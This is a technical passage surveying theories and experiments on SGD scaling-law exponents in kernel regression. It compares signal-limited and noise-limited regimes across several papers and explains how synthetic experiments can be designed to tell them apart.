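The same paper places MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, in the signal-dominated phase, with s at about 0.25. Every task with s below 1 is in that phase, because 2 − 1/q is always above 1. Being in it therefore doesn't show whether MNIST would be signal-limited with noisy labels, which would also require q to be above 4/3. The growing quantity also differs, because this analysis tracks the training loss of SGD that keeps drawing batches from a fixed dataset.

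### Targets with a finite norm

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) call a task hard if s is below 1 and easy if s is above 1, so easy targets are those in the kernel's function space. They add a "super-easy" class for s above 2 − 1/q, where multiplicative noise can determine the rate. In this setting, the labels have no noise, the learning rate and batch size are fixed, and the number of steps grows.

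With fixed features, the exponent in the number of steps doesn't change its form at s = 1. The boundary matters because Bordelon and colleagues also let the features train. As the features grow, learning speeds up. If the risk falls as t^(−χ) with χ below 1, this growth stretches the intrinsic time from t to about t^(2−χ). The signal term is then t^(−s(2−χ)), and setting its exponent equal to χ gives

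χ = 2s/(1+s).

This is larger than s only if s is below 1. For s = 0.3, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.30 to 0.46. In the paper's simulations, feature learning raised the exponent for a task with s = 0.4, but for a task with s = 1.2 it reduced the risk only by a constant factor.

Every signal-limited task is also hard in this sense, since 1 − 1/q is below 1. Tasks with s between 1 − 1/q and 1 are hard but not signal-limited, and this range is widest for high-capacity kernels.

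### A fixed computing budget

Paquette and colleagues let the computing budget C grow and choose the number of trainable weights M that gives the lowest risk. With batch size 1, C is the number of steps times M. The labels are again perfect, and the learning rate is constant.

Their model compresses the features with a random matrix, which adds two terms to the risk. The first, of order M^(−q min(1,s)), comes from the part of the target that M weights cannot represent. The second, of order T^(−(1−1/q))/M, appears only for s above 1. It arises because the matrix scatters a little of each strong feature over many weak directions, where SGD learns it slowly.

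For q above 1 there are three phases, and their boundaries are the ones that Bordelon and colleagues use:

| Phase | Range of s | Terms that balance at the best M | Best M | Exponent in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | below 1 | signal and model size | C^(1/(q+1)) | sq/(q+1) |
| II | 1 to 2 − 1/q | signal and distortion | C^(1−q/(sq+1)) | sq/(sq+1) |
| III | above 2 − 1/q | multiplicative noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | 1 − 1/(2q) |

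The other four of the "4+3 phases" have q below 1, which the capacity condition excludes.

The exponent in Phase II is the same expression as the minimax rate, but it applies to computation instead of data and does not come from label noise. The expressions match because C is proportional to TM at a constant learning rate, which makes the distortion term T^(−(1−1/q))/M proportional to T^(1/q)/C, the label-noise term with C in place of D. A slope of sq/(sq+1) on a plot of risk against computation is therefore not evidence that label noise limits the risk.

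This scheme also has no boundary at 1 − 1/q, because label noise creates that boundary. Paquette and colleagues note that adding label noise would leave their laws unchanged up to the scale where the noise becomes the limiting factor. Beyond that scale, more computation doesn't help, because at a constant learning rate the label-noise term doesn't shrink in longer runs.

They measured an exponent of 0.648 at the edge between Phases II and III, against a prediction of 0.643, using models with 200 to 12,800 weights. Elsewhere the phases can be harder to tell apart. In Phase III, multiplicative noise takes some time to become the larger error, so a small experiment may show the balance that belongs to Phase II.

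### Why an isotropic prior cannot separate the regimes

Lin and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, kept the label noise and let both D and M vary. Their main theorem assumes an isotropic prior, meaning that the target's coefficients are random and have the same mean square in every direction. With |θ*_j|² equal to 1 on average, the target's energies are

λ_j|θ*_j|² ≈ j^(−q).

The source condition requires these energies to fall as j^(−(1+sq)), so 1 + sq = q and

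s = 1 − 1/q.

The isotropic prior therefore puts the task on the boundary for any q. Lin and colleagues write a for q, and their data exponent is (a − 1)/a. Both formulas give this value, the signal-limited one because s = 1 − 1/q and the noise-limited one because sq/(sq+1) = (q − 1)/q.

The simulations agree well with the prediction. The fitted data exponents were 0.34 for q = 1.5 and 0.49 for q = 2, compared with predicted values of 0.33 and 0.5. But these results would also fit a theory in which the risk always falls as D^(−s), or one in which SGD always reaches the minimax rate.

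The boundary also affects how Lin and colleagues explain the shape of empirical scaling laws. Classical theory includes a variance term that grows with model size, but the fitted laws for language models don't. They argue that this term goes unseen because the variance is of strictly higher order than the other errors. When the model has plenty of weights, their own formulas support only a weaker claim. Apart from logarithms, the bias is about T^(−(1−1/q)) and the variance about T^(1/q)/D, so the variance is smaller only by a factor of T/D, which is roughly the initial learning rate. At their rate of 0.1, the variance is about a tenth of the bias, ignoring constants. That makes the variance harder to see, but it falls as the same power of D as the bias.

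A second theorem in the paper does separate the regimes. It covers any s below 1, with tasks termed hard for s up to 1 − 1/q and easy for larger s. This hard/easy boundary is the same as the one for one-pass SGD. For s of 1 or more, the paper's upper and lower bounds do not match.

In both of their regimes, the finite-model term M^(−sq) eventually dominates, and more data then stops helping.

Label noise also changes how fast the risk falls with compute, C. For an easy task, balancing the data and model terms gives an exponent of sq/(sq+2) in C. With s = 0.9 and q = 4, the exponent is 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the same task in Phase Ia, where the labels are perfect.

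### Ridge regression on nearly clean labels

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, studied ridge regression with Gaussian features. The label-noise variance σ² stays fixed, the number of samples D grows, and the best penalty is found again for each D. At first the risk falls as if the labels were perfect, and later it falls at the minimax rate. For s up to 2, the two rates are

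- D^(−sq) while the effect of label noise is negligible
- D^(−sq/(sq+1)) once label noise matters.

With s = 0.3 and q = 4, the exponent drops from 1.2 to 0.545. One-pass SGD has an exponent of only 0.30 on this task, even with perfect labels.

Ridge regression is faster on clean labels because it solves for the target's coefficients directly instead of in steps. D samples give D linear equations for these coefficients. With a tiny penalty, ridge regression solves all of them at once and determines about D directions, which leaves an energy of about D^(−sq) in the remaining directions. One-pass SGD learns only about D^(1/q) directions, which leaves an energy of about D^(−s). With 10,000 samples and q = 4, ridge regression learns about 10,000 directions and SGD about 10. Gradient descent on the same samples could match ridge regression, but it would need an intrinsic time of about D^q.

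When the labels are noisy, this approach adds an error of about σ²D/D = σ², because it fits D directions to D labels. This error doesn't shrink as D grows, so the risk levels off at about σ² if the penalty stays close to zero. For the risk to keep falling, ridge regression needs a larger penalty, so that it fits only the D^(1/(sq+1)) directions that can be estimated despite the noise.

The extra error is negligible until D^(−sq) falls to σ². With σ² = 0.01 and q = 4, this happens at about 3 samples for s = 1 and 46 for s = 0.3. Cui and colleagues expect the minimax rate in both cases once D is well above 1/σ², or 100. SGD has a similar crossover for s = 1, but at about 10^8 samples, because its signal term falls much more slowly. For s = 0.3, SGD's exponent never changes. A dataset can therefore be in the "noisy regime" for ridge regression while the label noise has almost no effect on well-tuned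 SGD.

The rate D^(−sq) relies on Gaussian features, for which each sample carries some information about every direction. Varre and colleagues compared their bound for SGD with an earlier bound for a truncated form of kernel ridge regression, also without label noise but under more general conditions. The two bounds agree for s between 1 − 1/q and 1, and the ridge regression bound is strictly better for s below 1 − 1/q. The value 1 − 1/q can therefore appear without label noise, but here it marks where two algorithms' upper bounds start to differ, not a boundary between two kinds of error.

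### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) classifies scaling regimes by the relative sizes of the dataset and the model, not by the exponents s and q.

Scaling is variance-limited when the model size stays fixed and the dataset becomes very large. The loss then approaches the best value the model can reach, and the remaining gap falls as 1/D whatever the task, because averages over D samples have a variance proportional to 1/D. The same argument works when the dataset is fixed and the model grows. "Variance" here means the variation between random datasets or between random sets of features, which exists even when the labels are perfect.

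Scaling is resolution-limited if the model is so large that only the dataset restricts it, or if the dataset is so large that only the model's size does. In the first case, more data lets the model resolve finer detail in the target. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour in a dataset of size D falls as D^(−1/d), so halving that distance takes 16 times as much data when d = 4. The scaling exponent in this regime depends on the data.

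Bahri and colleagues also solve a linear example with clean labels, in which the model fits the training data exactly. Like Lin and colleagues, they give the target's coefficients the same variance in every direction, so s is again 1 − 1/q. The resolution-limited loss falls as D^(−(q−1)), which is the ridge rate D^(−sq) for clean labels. For the same spectrum and target, one-pass SGD has an exponent of 1 − 1/q. At q = 2, the exponent is 1 for ridge and 0.5 for one-pass SGD, so we can infer little about a task from a measured exponent unless we know the training method.

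*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) calls the limit of unlimited data "variance limited", whereas Bahri and colleagues would call the improvement with model size in that limit resolution-limited.

They also divide ridge regression on M random features into "variance-dominated" and "bias-dominated" regions, this time with noisy labels. The region depends on how the penalty and M change with D, so the person training the model can move from one to the other. With the best penalty and enough features, ridge regression reaches the minimax rate for every s up to 2. The smallest sufficient M grows as

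- D^(1/(sq+1)) for s below 1
- D^(1−q/(sq+1)) for s between 1 and 2.

Below s = 1, the model needs as many random features as there are directions that the labels can resolve. Above s = 1, it needs more. For s = 1.5 and q = 4, the labels resolve about D^0.14 directions, but the model needs D^0.43 features. The boundary at s = 1 therefore also appears with noisy labels when the features are random.

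Two of the earlier papers disagree about the model-size term. Bordelon and colleagues list it as M^(−q min(2,s)), while Paquette and colleagues have M^(−q min(1,s)). Defilippis and colleagues also give a formula for the risk with unlimited data, and under the two power laws it matches Paquette and colleagues' term.

### The three tasks under each scheme

All three tasks have q = 4. Each number is the exponent on the quantity that grows, ignoring logarithms. Lin and colleagues' exponent applies to a model with enough weights.

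| Scheme | What grows | Label noise | s = 0.3 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD, tuned schedule | data | yes | signal-limited, 0.30 | noise-limited, 0.80 | noise-limited, 0.89 |
| Varre and colleagues; *A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions* | steps | no | signal-dominated, 0.30 | signal-dominated, 1 | noise-dominated, 1.75 |
| Bordelon and colleagues | steps | no | hard, 0.30, or 0.46 with feature learning | between hard and easy, 1 | super-easy, 1.75 |
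| Paquette and colleagues | computation | no | Phase Ia, 0.24 | between Phases I and II, 0.80 | Phase III, 0.88 |
| Lin and colleagues | data | yes | hard, 0.30 | bounds don't match | bounds don't match |
| Cui and colleagues | data | yes | noiseless 1.2, then noisy 0.55 | noiseless 4, then noisy 0.80 | noiseless 8, then noisy 0.89 |
| Bahri and colleagues | data or model size | no | either regime | either regime | either regime |

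## How is an experiment built to test the predicted exponents?

A synthetic regression problem gives the most direct test of the exponents, because the experimenter chooses s and q and knows the best possible loss exactly. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Choose s and q well inside one regime.
2. Build a problem with a finite number of features whose eigenvalues and target energies follow the two power laws.
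3. Fix the variance of the label noise.
4. Choose data budgets in a geometric series, for example by repeated doubling.
5. Train SGD at each budget and average the final excess risk over many runs.
6. Fit a straight line to log risk against log D, and compare its slope with the prediction.

### Generating the problem

In their SignSGD paper, Wang and colleagues used 512 independent Gaussian features with eigenvalues exactly j^(−q). They set the size of the jth target coefficient to j^(−(1+sq−q)/2), so the energies were exactly j^(−(1+sq)). The label noise had variance 1, and all weights started at zero.

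Plain SGD on such a problem doesn't need random runs. Let m_j be the mean squared error of the weight in direction j, and let E = ½ Σ λ_j m_j be the expected excess risk. For Gaussian features, one step with learning rate η and batch size B changes m_j to

(1 − ηλ_j)² m_j + (η²/B) λ_j (λ_j m_j + 2E + σ²).

The first term is the shrinking error and the second is the variance of the gradient noise. Repeating this update gives the exact average over infinitely many runs, and each step takes one pass through the list of features. Wang and colleagues used such an exact recursion to compute SGD's risk. SignSGD has no such formula because taking signs is not linear, so they averaged 64 runs instead.

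Where no recursion exists, the number of runs matters. If the remaining noise is spread evenly over about ten directions, the noise term varies around its mean by roughly 45% for a single run, 14% for an average of 10 runs, and 2% for an average of 500.

### Tuning the learning rate or setting it by theory

Published experiments choose the learning rate in two ways, and these test different claims.

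One protocol is to search for the best peak learning rate at every data budget. Wang and colleagues did this in the SignSGD paper for s = 0.3 and q = 4, with single samples, a schedule that decays as (1 − k/D)^4, and six budgets from 1,000 to 32,000. Li and colleagues did the same in their schedule paper for s = 0.8 and q = 5, averaging 500 runs per point. This protocol tests whether the predicted exponent is the best SGD can achieve with the given schedule, because the search could find a learning rate that gives a better one.

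The other protocol takes the powers of D from the theory and tests whether they produce the predicted rate. In the momentum paper, Wang and colleagues used 4,096 features, σ = 0.1 and seven data budgets from 2,000 to 128,000. They increased the batch size as D^0, D^0.4 or D^0.8, scaled the learning rate and momentum with the theoretical powers of D, and tuned only the constant factors. Each point is the average of 10 runs, with the risk averaged over the last 1% of steps. Li and colleagues used a stricter version in their 2025 paper, setting the peak learning rate to 0.05 times a power of D and tuning nothing.

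| Experiment | s, q | Predicted exponents for SGD | Learning rate | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SignSGD paper | 0.3, 4 | 0.30 | tuned at every budget | exact recursion |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 0.8, 5 | 0.80 (power decay), 0.71 (cosine) | tuned at every budget | 500 runs |
| Wang and colleagues, momentum paper | 0.3, 4 | 0.23, 0.18 and 0.06 for the three batch sizes | theoretical power, tuned constant | 10 runs |
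| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 0.5, 4 | 0.33 (constant), 0.5 (exponential decay and WSD, ignoring logarithms) | theoretical power, fixed constant | 200 runs |

All four experiments agree well with the theory, but agreement under the second protocol is weaker evidence about what limits the risk. For example, in the momentum paper's case of single samples and a constant learning rate, the recipe makes η proportional to D^(−s/(s+1)). With that choice, the signal term alone falls at the predicted rate, so the slope would be the same even if the labels had no noise.

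This is a practical concern in that experiment because the label noise is low. With σ = 0.1 and constants ignored, the risk is about (ηD)^(−0.3) + 0.01η. If η can be at most 1, the best learning rate is 1 at 2,000 samples and still about 0.9 at 128,000, whereas the recipe lowers η by a factor of 2.6 over the same range. A full search should therefore give a nearly constant learning rate and a slope of about 0.25, while a narrow search around the recipe would give a slope of 0.23. These slopes are too close to tell the two cases apart, but the learning rates differ enough to do so.

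The test with s = 0.8 and q = 5 can't distinguish the two regimes, because the problem lies on the boundary between them. It can still show the effect of cosine decay, which was its purpose. In an appendix, Li and colleagues ran cosine, linear and 1-sqrt decay on four problems each, including problems on both sides of the boundary, and the slopes again agreed well with the predictions.

### Three signatures besides the slope

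A slope of 0.3 could have several causes, such as a poor schedule or too few features. Three other measurements help identify the cause.

The best learning rate should stay constant as D grows if signal limits the risk, and fall as a power of D if noise does. Dieuleveut and Bach tested this kind of prediction and measured a power of −0.51, against a predicted −0.5. A constant best rate is convincing evidence that signal limits the risk only if it equals the stability ceiling, so the experimenter has to measure the ceiling separately. In the momentum paper, Wang and colleagues measured it by running 2,000 steps at each of 50 learning rates between about 0.001 and 8. They counted a run as stable if its average risk over the last 20 steps was below 1. For SGD with q = 1.5, the ceiling stayed of order one as the batch size rose from 4 to 128.

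For Gaussian features, the recursion above also gives the ceiling on the learning rate directly. With a constant learning rate η and one sample per step, the risk stays bounded as long as the sum of ηλ_j/(2 − 2ηλ_j) over all directions is below 1. When the eigenvalues are exactly j^(−q), the ceiling is about 0.66 for q = 4 and 0.52 for q = 1.5.

As the data budget increases, the critical batch size should stay constant in the signal-limited regime and grow in the noise-limited one. Its exponent should be the negative of the best learning rate's exponent, so each measurement can be used to check the other. In the SignSGD paper, Wang and colleagues measured the critical batch size for s = 1 and q = 4 at seven budgets from 2,000 to 128,000. They divided each risk by the best single-sample risk at the same budget and increased the batch size until this ratio first exceeded 1.2. They ignored any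 larger batch size whose ratio fell back to 1.2 or below, and tested more batch sizes near the crossing.

At 32,000 samples, SGD's critical batch size was 16. The signal and noise sums for this problem give about 20 when the learning rate is capped at 1, as in the experiment. SignSGD's critical batch size at the same budget was 2,000 with a cap of 1 but 256 with the theoretical cap of B^(−1/2), so a critical batch size is hard to interpret without knowing the range of learning rates allowed. Wang and colleagues note that the experiment with the cap of 1 doesn't directly test the theoretical exponent.

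Extra passes over the same data should improve the exponent only in the signal-limited regime. The recursion doesn't apply to repeated data because a reused sample is not independent of the weights, so this test needs real datasets and repeated runs. Both the learning rate and the number of passes need tuning. In their simulations of repeated data, Yan and colleagues used 100,000 dimensions and tuned every learning rate. Their theorem for one of these problems requires the number of dimensions to grow as a power of the total number of steps, not just of the number of distinct samples.

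### How precise the slope has to be

The schedule test compares exponents of 0.80 and 0.71, and the risks they predict diverge by only about 24% for each tenfold increase in data. Over the budgets in the SignSGD paper, from 1,000 to 32,000, the same difference in exponents would make the predicted risks diverge by 39%. With six budgets that double each time, an independent random error of 2% in each average is manageable, since it gives the fitted slope a standard error of about 0.007. Errors of 14% would raise the standard error to about 0.05, more than half the difference between the two predicted exponents.

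Systematic errors don't shrink with more runs. Choosing the learning rate with the lowest average risk favours settings that did well by chance, and the size of this effect varies with the budget. For the optimizers that needed random runs in the critical-batch experiment, Wang and colleagues selected the learning rate with one set of random numbers and measured the final risk with an independent set.

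*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) describes a related bias. Each batch size covers only budgets between 1,000 and 10,000 times the batch size, so the number of curves to compare falls from four to one as the budget grows. The smallest of four noisy values tends to be too low. If the tuned losses scatter by 5%, the minimum of four lies about 5% below their mean, which flattens the slope by about 0.02 over a tenfold range of budgets. The paper corrects for this by fitting all batch sizes together, with one common slope and a separate level for each.

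The experimenter also chooses which range of points to fit, and choosing it after seeing the curves can move the slope towards the expected value. The same paper fits its curves of loss against training steps over the same fixed late window for all optimizers.

Reporting the fitted slope as a number also helps. Some of the plots in these experiments show lines with the predicted slope instead of fitted ones, and an error of 0.05 is hard to see on a logarithmic axis. The slopes reported in earlier work by Dieuleveut and Bach, and by Lin and colleagues, differed from the predicted values by 0.01 to 0.05.

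### Too few features

A computer can simulate only a finite number of features, M, and the effect on the slope depends on whether the target is cut off too. If the target has components that the model can't represent, the risk levels off at about M^(−sq), which makes the slope too flat. If the experimenter also removes those components from the target, as in the SignSGD paper, the risk has no floor and falls too quickly once SGD approaches the last feature, which makes the slope too steep.

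In either case, M has to be well above J, the number of directions that SGD learns. J is about D^(1/q) in the signal-limited regime and D^(1/(sq+1)) in the noise-limited one. The missing energy is about (M/J)^(−sq) of the excess risk, so to keep it below 5%, M has to be at least J × 20^(1/(sq)). The table gives the result for 100,000 samples, ignoring constants.

| s | q | Regime | Directions learned | Features needed |
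|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | noise-limited | 10 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 4 | signal-limited | 18 | 220 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | noise-limited | 190 | 2,300 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | signal-limited | 2,200 | 47 million |

The last problem is practically impossible to simulate because its energy is spread over too many directions. The experiments with q = 4 are much safer. The 512 features in the SignSGD paper were more than enough for SGD, which learns only about 13 directions from 32,000 samples when s = 0.3. SignSGD learns about 110, so the missing energy may have made SignSGD's slope slightly too steep at the largest budgets.

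Li and colleagues express the same limit as a time. With M features, the power laws hold up to an intrinsic time of about M^q. For M = 128, that is about 1,400 when q = 1.5 and 270 million when q = 4.

### Too little label noise

An experiment needs label noise to reach the noise-limited regime. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) compares SignSGD with SGD on noiseless labels. In that setting, SGD does best with a learning rate near the stability ceiling on every task, easy or hard.

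A small amount of label noise can have the same effect up to large sample sizes, because the noise-limited slope appears only beyond about (σ²)^(−1/(s−1+1/q)) samples. For σ² = 0.01, this threshold is 10^8 samples in the earlier example with s = 1 and q = 4, but only about 19,000 for s = 0.8 and q = 1.5. Setting σ² = 1 avoids most of the problem, and choosing a task further from the boundary helps further.

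### Problems near the boundary

With s = 0.7 and q = 4, the task is signal-limited because s is below the boundary of 0.75. At the highest stable learning rate, the signal term falls as D^(−0.7) and the noise term as D^(−0.75), so the ratio of noise to signal falls only as D^(−0.05). A thousand times more data reduces this ratio by 29%, and a tenfold reduction would require 10^20 times more data. If the two terms are equal at the start of an experiment, both will still contribute substantially to the risk at the end.

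The slope wouldn't settle the question either, because the signal-limited exponent is 0.70 and the minimax exponent is 0.74, a difference of about 9% in risk per tenfold increase in data. For s = 0.3 and the same q, the exponents are 0.30 and 0.545, and the difference is 76%.

### Logarithms that look like exponents

Over two or three powers of ten in D, a factor of log D looks like a change of slope. For s = 1 and q = 4, the predicted exponent is 0.80. The WSD schedule that Li and colleagues analysed in 2025 adds a factor of (log D)^0.6, which lowers the slope between 1,000 and 100,000 samples to about 0.73. Exponential decay adds (log D)^0.8 and lowers it to about 0.71. An experimenter who leaves the logarithm out of the fit could therefore reject a correct theory.

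Power decay has no logarithm in theory when p > q − 1, but a p just above this threshold helps little at realistic budgets. The noise term is an integral over the remaining intrinsic time r. For q = 4 and p = 4, its integrand falls as r^(−0.95), only slightly more slowly than 1/r, whose integral is a logarithm. Evaluating the full signal and noise sums for s = 1, q = 4 and σ = 1 gives a slope of about 0.75 between 2,000 and 160,000 samples, even with perfect tuning.

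The schedule test with q = 5 is even closer to the threshold. With p = 4.2, the integrand falls as r^(−0.992), so the noise term behaves almost exactly as if it had the logarithm. Wherever noise contributes much of the risk, the slope should be visibly below 0.80. The reported agreement with 0.80 is therefore not a precise measurement of the limiting exponent.

A smaller q reduces this error because SGD learns more directions from the same data. Another solution is to compare the measurements with the full sums instead of the limiting exponents. In a synthetic problem, the sums contain no fitted parameters, so they predict the curve's level as well as its slope.

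### Learning-rate grids and batch sizes

Too narrow a range of learning rates can make a noise-limited task look signal-limited. In the example with s = 1 and q = 4, the best peak learning rate calculated from the sums is about 0.26 for 2,000 samples and 0.13 for 32,000. If the grid stopped at 0.05, the best learning rate would appear to be 0.05 at both budgets. The risk slope would also move towards s = 1, the value for a run with too little intrinsic time. The grid should therefore extend upwards until SGD diverges, and far enough down that the best value is never the lowest one.

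The spacing of the learning-rate grid matters less. On the same task, if each rate in the grid is twice the previous one, the nearest rate differs from the best one by at most a factor of 1.41, and using it raises the risk by less than 2%. Measuring how the best rate scales requires a finer grid, or a parabola fitted through the three points with the lowest risk.

A batch size chosen out of habit can cause a similar error. If it is larger than the critical batch size, the task looks signal-limited until the critical batch size has grown to match it. The critical batch size was measured at 16 for 32,000 samples, and if it grows as D^0.2, it reaches 32 only at about a million samples. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* reports that SignGD also reaches its best exponent, one third, only if the batch size is tuned together with the learning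 rate, because the best batch size grows with the budget.

### A fitted offset

Fitting c + A × D^(−γ) instead of a pure power law adds a parameter, c, which can compensate for an error in γ. Suppose the true excess risk is D^(−0.3). A curve with γ = 0.4 and c = 0.014 matches it at 1,000 and 100,000 samples and is only 7% lower at 10,000. Fitting all the points would spread out this difference and make it even harder to notice.

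Synthetic problems don't need a fitted offset because the label noise sets the best possible loss exactly. Wang and colleagues fixed the offset at zero when they fitted their functional scaling law to the excess risk of synthetic runs.

### A design that separates the regimes

The experiment can compare two problems that have the same target energies but different kernels. Both have energies j^(−2.2), so sq = 1.2, but the eigenvalues are j^(−4) in the first and j^(−1.5) in the second. The first problem has q = 4 and s = 0.3, which is below the boundary of 0.75, so it is signal-limited. The second has q = 1.5 and s = 0.8, which is above the boundary of 0.33, so it is noise-limited. The minimax exponent is 0.545 for both, so any difference in their slopes comes from how well one-pass SGD can do with each kernel.

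The settings are the same for both problems:

- 4,096 independent Gaussian features, which leave out about 1% of the risk in the worse case at 100,000 samples
- label noise with variance 1
- eight budgets from 1,000 to 128,000, doubling each time
- single samples, with a learning rate that decays as (1 − k/D)², fast enough for both problems to reach their best exponents
- learning rates spaced by a factor of 1.2, from 0.005 up to the first value at which SGD diverges
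- the exact recursion for the expected risk, with 20 ordinary SGD runs at two of the budgets to check the code.

A laptop can run the recursion. The full set of budgets takes 255,000 steps per learning-rate setting, and each step updates 4,096 numbers.

The design includes three further experiments. The first repeats the search for batch sizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on, with learning rates up to 1, and records where the risk first exceeds 1.2 times its single-sample value. The second quadruples the noise variance at the larger budgets. The third reuses the data and searches for the learning rate and number of passes that give the lowest average risk, using 100 random datasets at each size of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 samples.

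| Measurement | q = 4, s = 0.3 | q = 1.5, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the risk, limiting exponent | 0.30 | 0.545 |
| Slope expected over these budgets | about 0.31 | about 0.53 |
| Best peak learning rate | stays close to the ceiling of 0.66 | falls as D^(−0.32), from about 0.13 to 0.03 |
| Critical batch size | constant | grows as D^0.32 |
| Effect of four times the noise variance at 100,000 samples | about 5% more risk | about twice the risk |
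| Best number of passes | grows as D^0.82 | constant |

The second row comes from the full signal and noise sums for these two problems, and the experimenter should record it before running the experiment. The two expected slopes differ by 0.22, which is several times the finite-size errors estimated above. The recursion has no random error, so a deviation of more than a few hundredths from either expected slope would need an explanation.

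If a measured slope differs from its prediction, the other rows of the table help find the cause. If the slope for q = 4 were near 0.53 while the best learning rate stayed at the ceiling, the theory of the signal-limited regime would be wrong. If the slope for q = 1.5 were too steep and quadrupling the noise hardly changed the risk, the budgets would be too small for label noise to matter. A slope of 0.3 for q = 4 with a falling best learning rate would mean that noise is limiting the risk, probably because the schedule leaves too much noise at the end.

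## Do the two regimes appear with real data and neural networks?

With real data and a fixed kernel, the exponents s and q have to be estimated. They may change during training if the model is a neural network.

### Estimating s and q from a dataset

The usual method computes the kernel value for every pair of P examples. The eigenvalues of the resulting P-by-P matrix, divided by P, estimate the λ_j. The squared projection of the labels onto each eigenvector, also divided by P, estimates the target's energy in that direction. Energies in single directions scatter widely, so it is better to fit sums over all directions beyond J. The eigenvalues beyond J sum to about J^(−(q−1)), and the energies sum to about J^(−sq).

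Both fits have a limited range. With P examples, we can estimate at most P directions, and the estimates for the weakest of these are unreliable. Label noise of variance σ² also adds about σ²/P to the apparent energy of every direction, which flattens the tail and makes s look smaller than it is.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues estimated the exponents for linear regression on MNIST and found s = 0.36 and q = 1.7. The boundary for this q is s = 0.41, so the task is signal-limited. They also found that the best number of passes over the data grew with the number of samples, as expected in the signal-limited regime.

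The task is only narrowly signal-limited, though. If q were 1.5 instead of 1.7, the same s would make it noise-limited. The exponents for one pass and for the minimax rate are 0.36 and 0.38, so the ratio of the two risks changes by about 5% with each tenfold increase in data. The predicted number of passes grows by only about 13% for the same increase, so the exponents alone would hardly produce visible growth.

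Learning curves give a second estimate. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic Learning Curves of Kernel Methods*, measured how the error of kernel methods falls with the number of training examples. With both kernels they tried, the error fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. If the labels are almost noise-free, this exponent is the product sq. A task is noise-limited only if q is at most 1 + sq, which is about 1.4 for MNIST and 1.1 for CIFAR-10. Since the theory also requires q to be above 1, CIFAR-10 would be signal-limited with almost any allowed kernel.

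Cui and colleagues found that ridge regression on real datasets can change from the noiseless rate to the minimax rate, as their theory predicts. This supports describing real data with two exponents. It doesn't test the boundary for one-pass SGD, because ridge regression reaches the minimax rate on both sides of that boundary.

### The length of the decay in small networks

For neural networks, most of the evidence is indirect. One prediction is that the learning rate should decay over the whole run on a noise-limited task, but only over the last part of it on a signal-limited one. Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on two pairs of tasks, each with a harder and an easier task. They held the learning rate constant, then lowered it linearly to zero, and varied the fraction of the run that the decay occupied.

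The first pair used a two-layer network with inputs on a circle. The target was a sum of cosine waves, in which the wave of frequency k had amplitude k^(−γ). With γ = 0.6, the energies fall as k^(−1.2), so sq is 0.2. A fixed kernel with these waves as its eigendirections would then be signal-limited for any q above 1.2. With γ = 10, the second wave has about a millionth of the first one's energy, so the network has to learn little more than a single cosine.

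In the second pair, ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, either sorted the CIFAR-100 photographs into all 100 classes or only separated animals from everything else. The table gives the best decay fraction in each case, based on averages over 32 runs for the circle and three for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, the fraction is of the training after a short warmup.

| Experiment | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Harder task | Easier task |
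|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.1 | same in both | 0.5 | 1 |
| Circle | 0.05 | same in both | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.2 | 1 |

The best decay was shorter for the harder task in every case, though the easier circle task at the lower peak did almost as well with a fraction of 1 as with 0.9. Raising the batch size shortened the best decay on the 100-class task, which also fits the theory, since larger batches move a task towards the signal-limited regime.

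But the peak learning rate was the same for both tasks and every decay fraction, so two noise-limited tasks with different best learning rates could produce the same pattern. Lengthening a linear decay lowers the average learning rate and so reduces the intrinsic time, by half when the decay takes up the whole run. A long decay therefore helps the easier task if the peak is too high for it, and a short decay helps the harder task if the peak is too low. This effect may also appear in the results on the circle, where halving the peak shortened the best decay for both targets.

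The CIFAR-100 experiment also differs from the theory in that training made five passes over the images and used momentum and weight decay, and the score was classification accuracy instead of excess risk. The two tasks also differ in the number of outputs. A more direct test would retune the peak learning rate for every decay fraction and repeat the comparison with more data. The best fraction should then shrink as a power of D on a signal-limited task and stay at 1 on a noise-limited one.

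### Batch size in larger networks

In their momentum paper, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tried every power of two from 1 to 4,096 as the batch size and trained each run for the equivalent of three passes over the images. They held the learning rate constant within each run and tuned both it and the momentum factor for each batch size. Polyak momentum reached about the same best loss as SGD but maintained it up to much larger batch sizes. Nesterov momentum did better than both at large batch sizes.

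Their theory predicts this order, and they describe the agreement as qualitative. They ran each setting with a single random seed. The result also doesn't show which side of the boundary at 1 − 1/q ImageNet is on, because at a constant learning rate the theory predicts the same order of methods for every s and q.

The same paper also examines the stability ceiling, one of the theory's ingredients, in a smaller experiment. It trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 steps at many learning rates and records which runs stay stable. As in kernel regression, the highest stable learning rate for SGD is roughly constant except at the smallest batch sizes. All the runs have the same length, so the experiment doesn't check whether the ceiling is also independent of the data budget.

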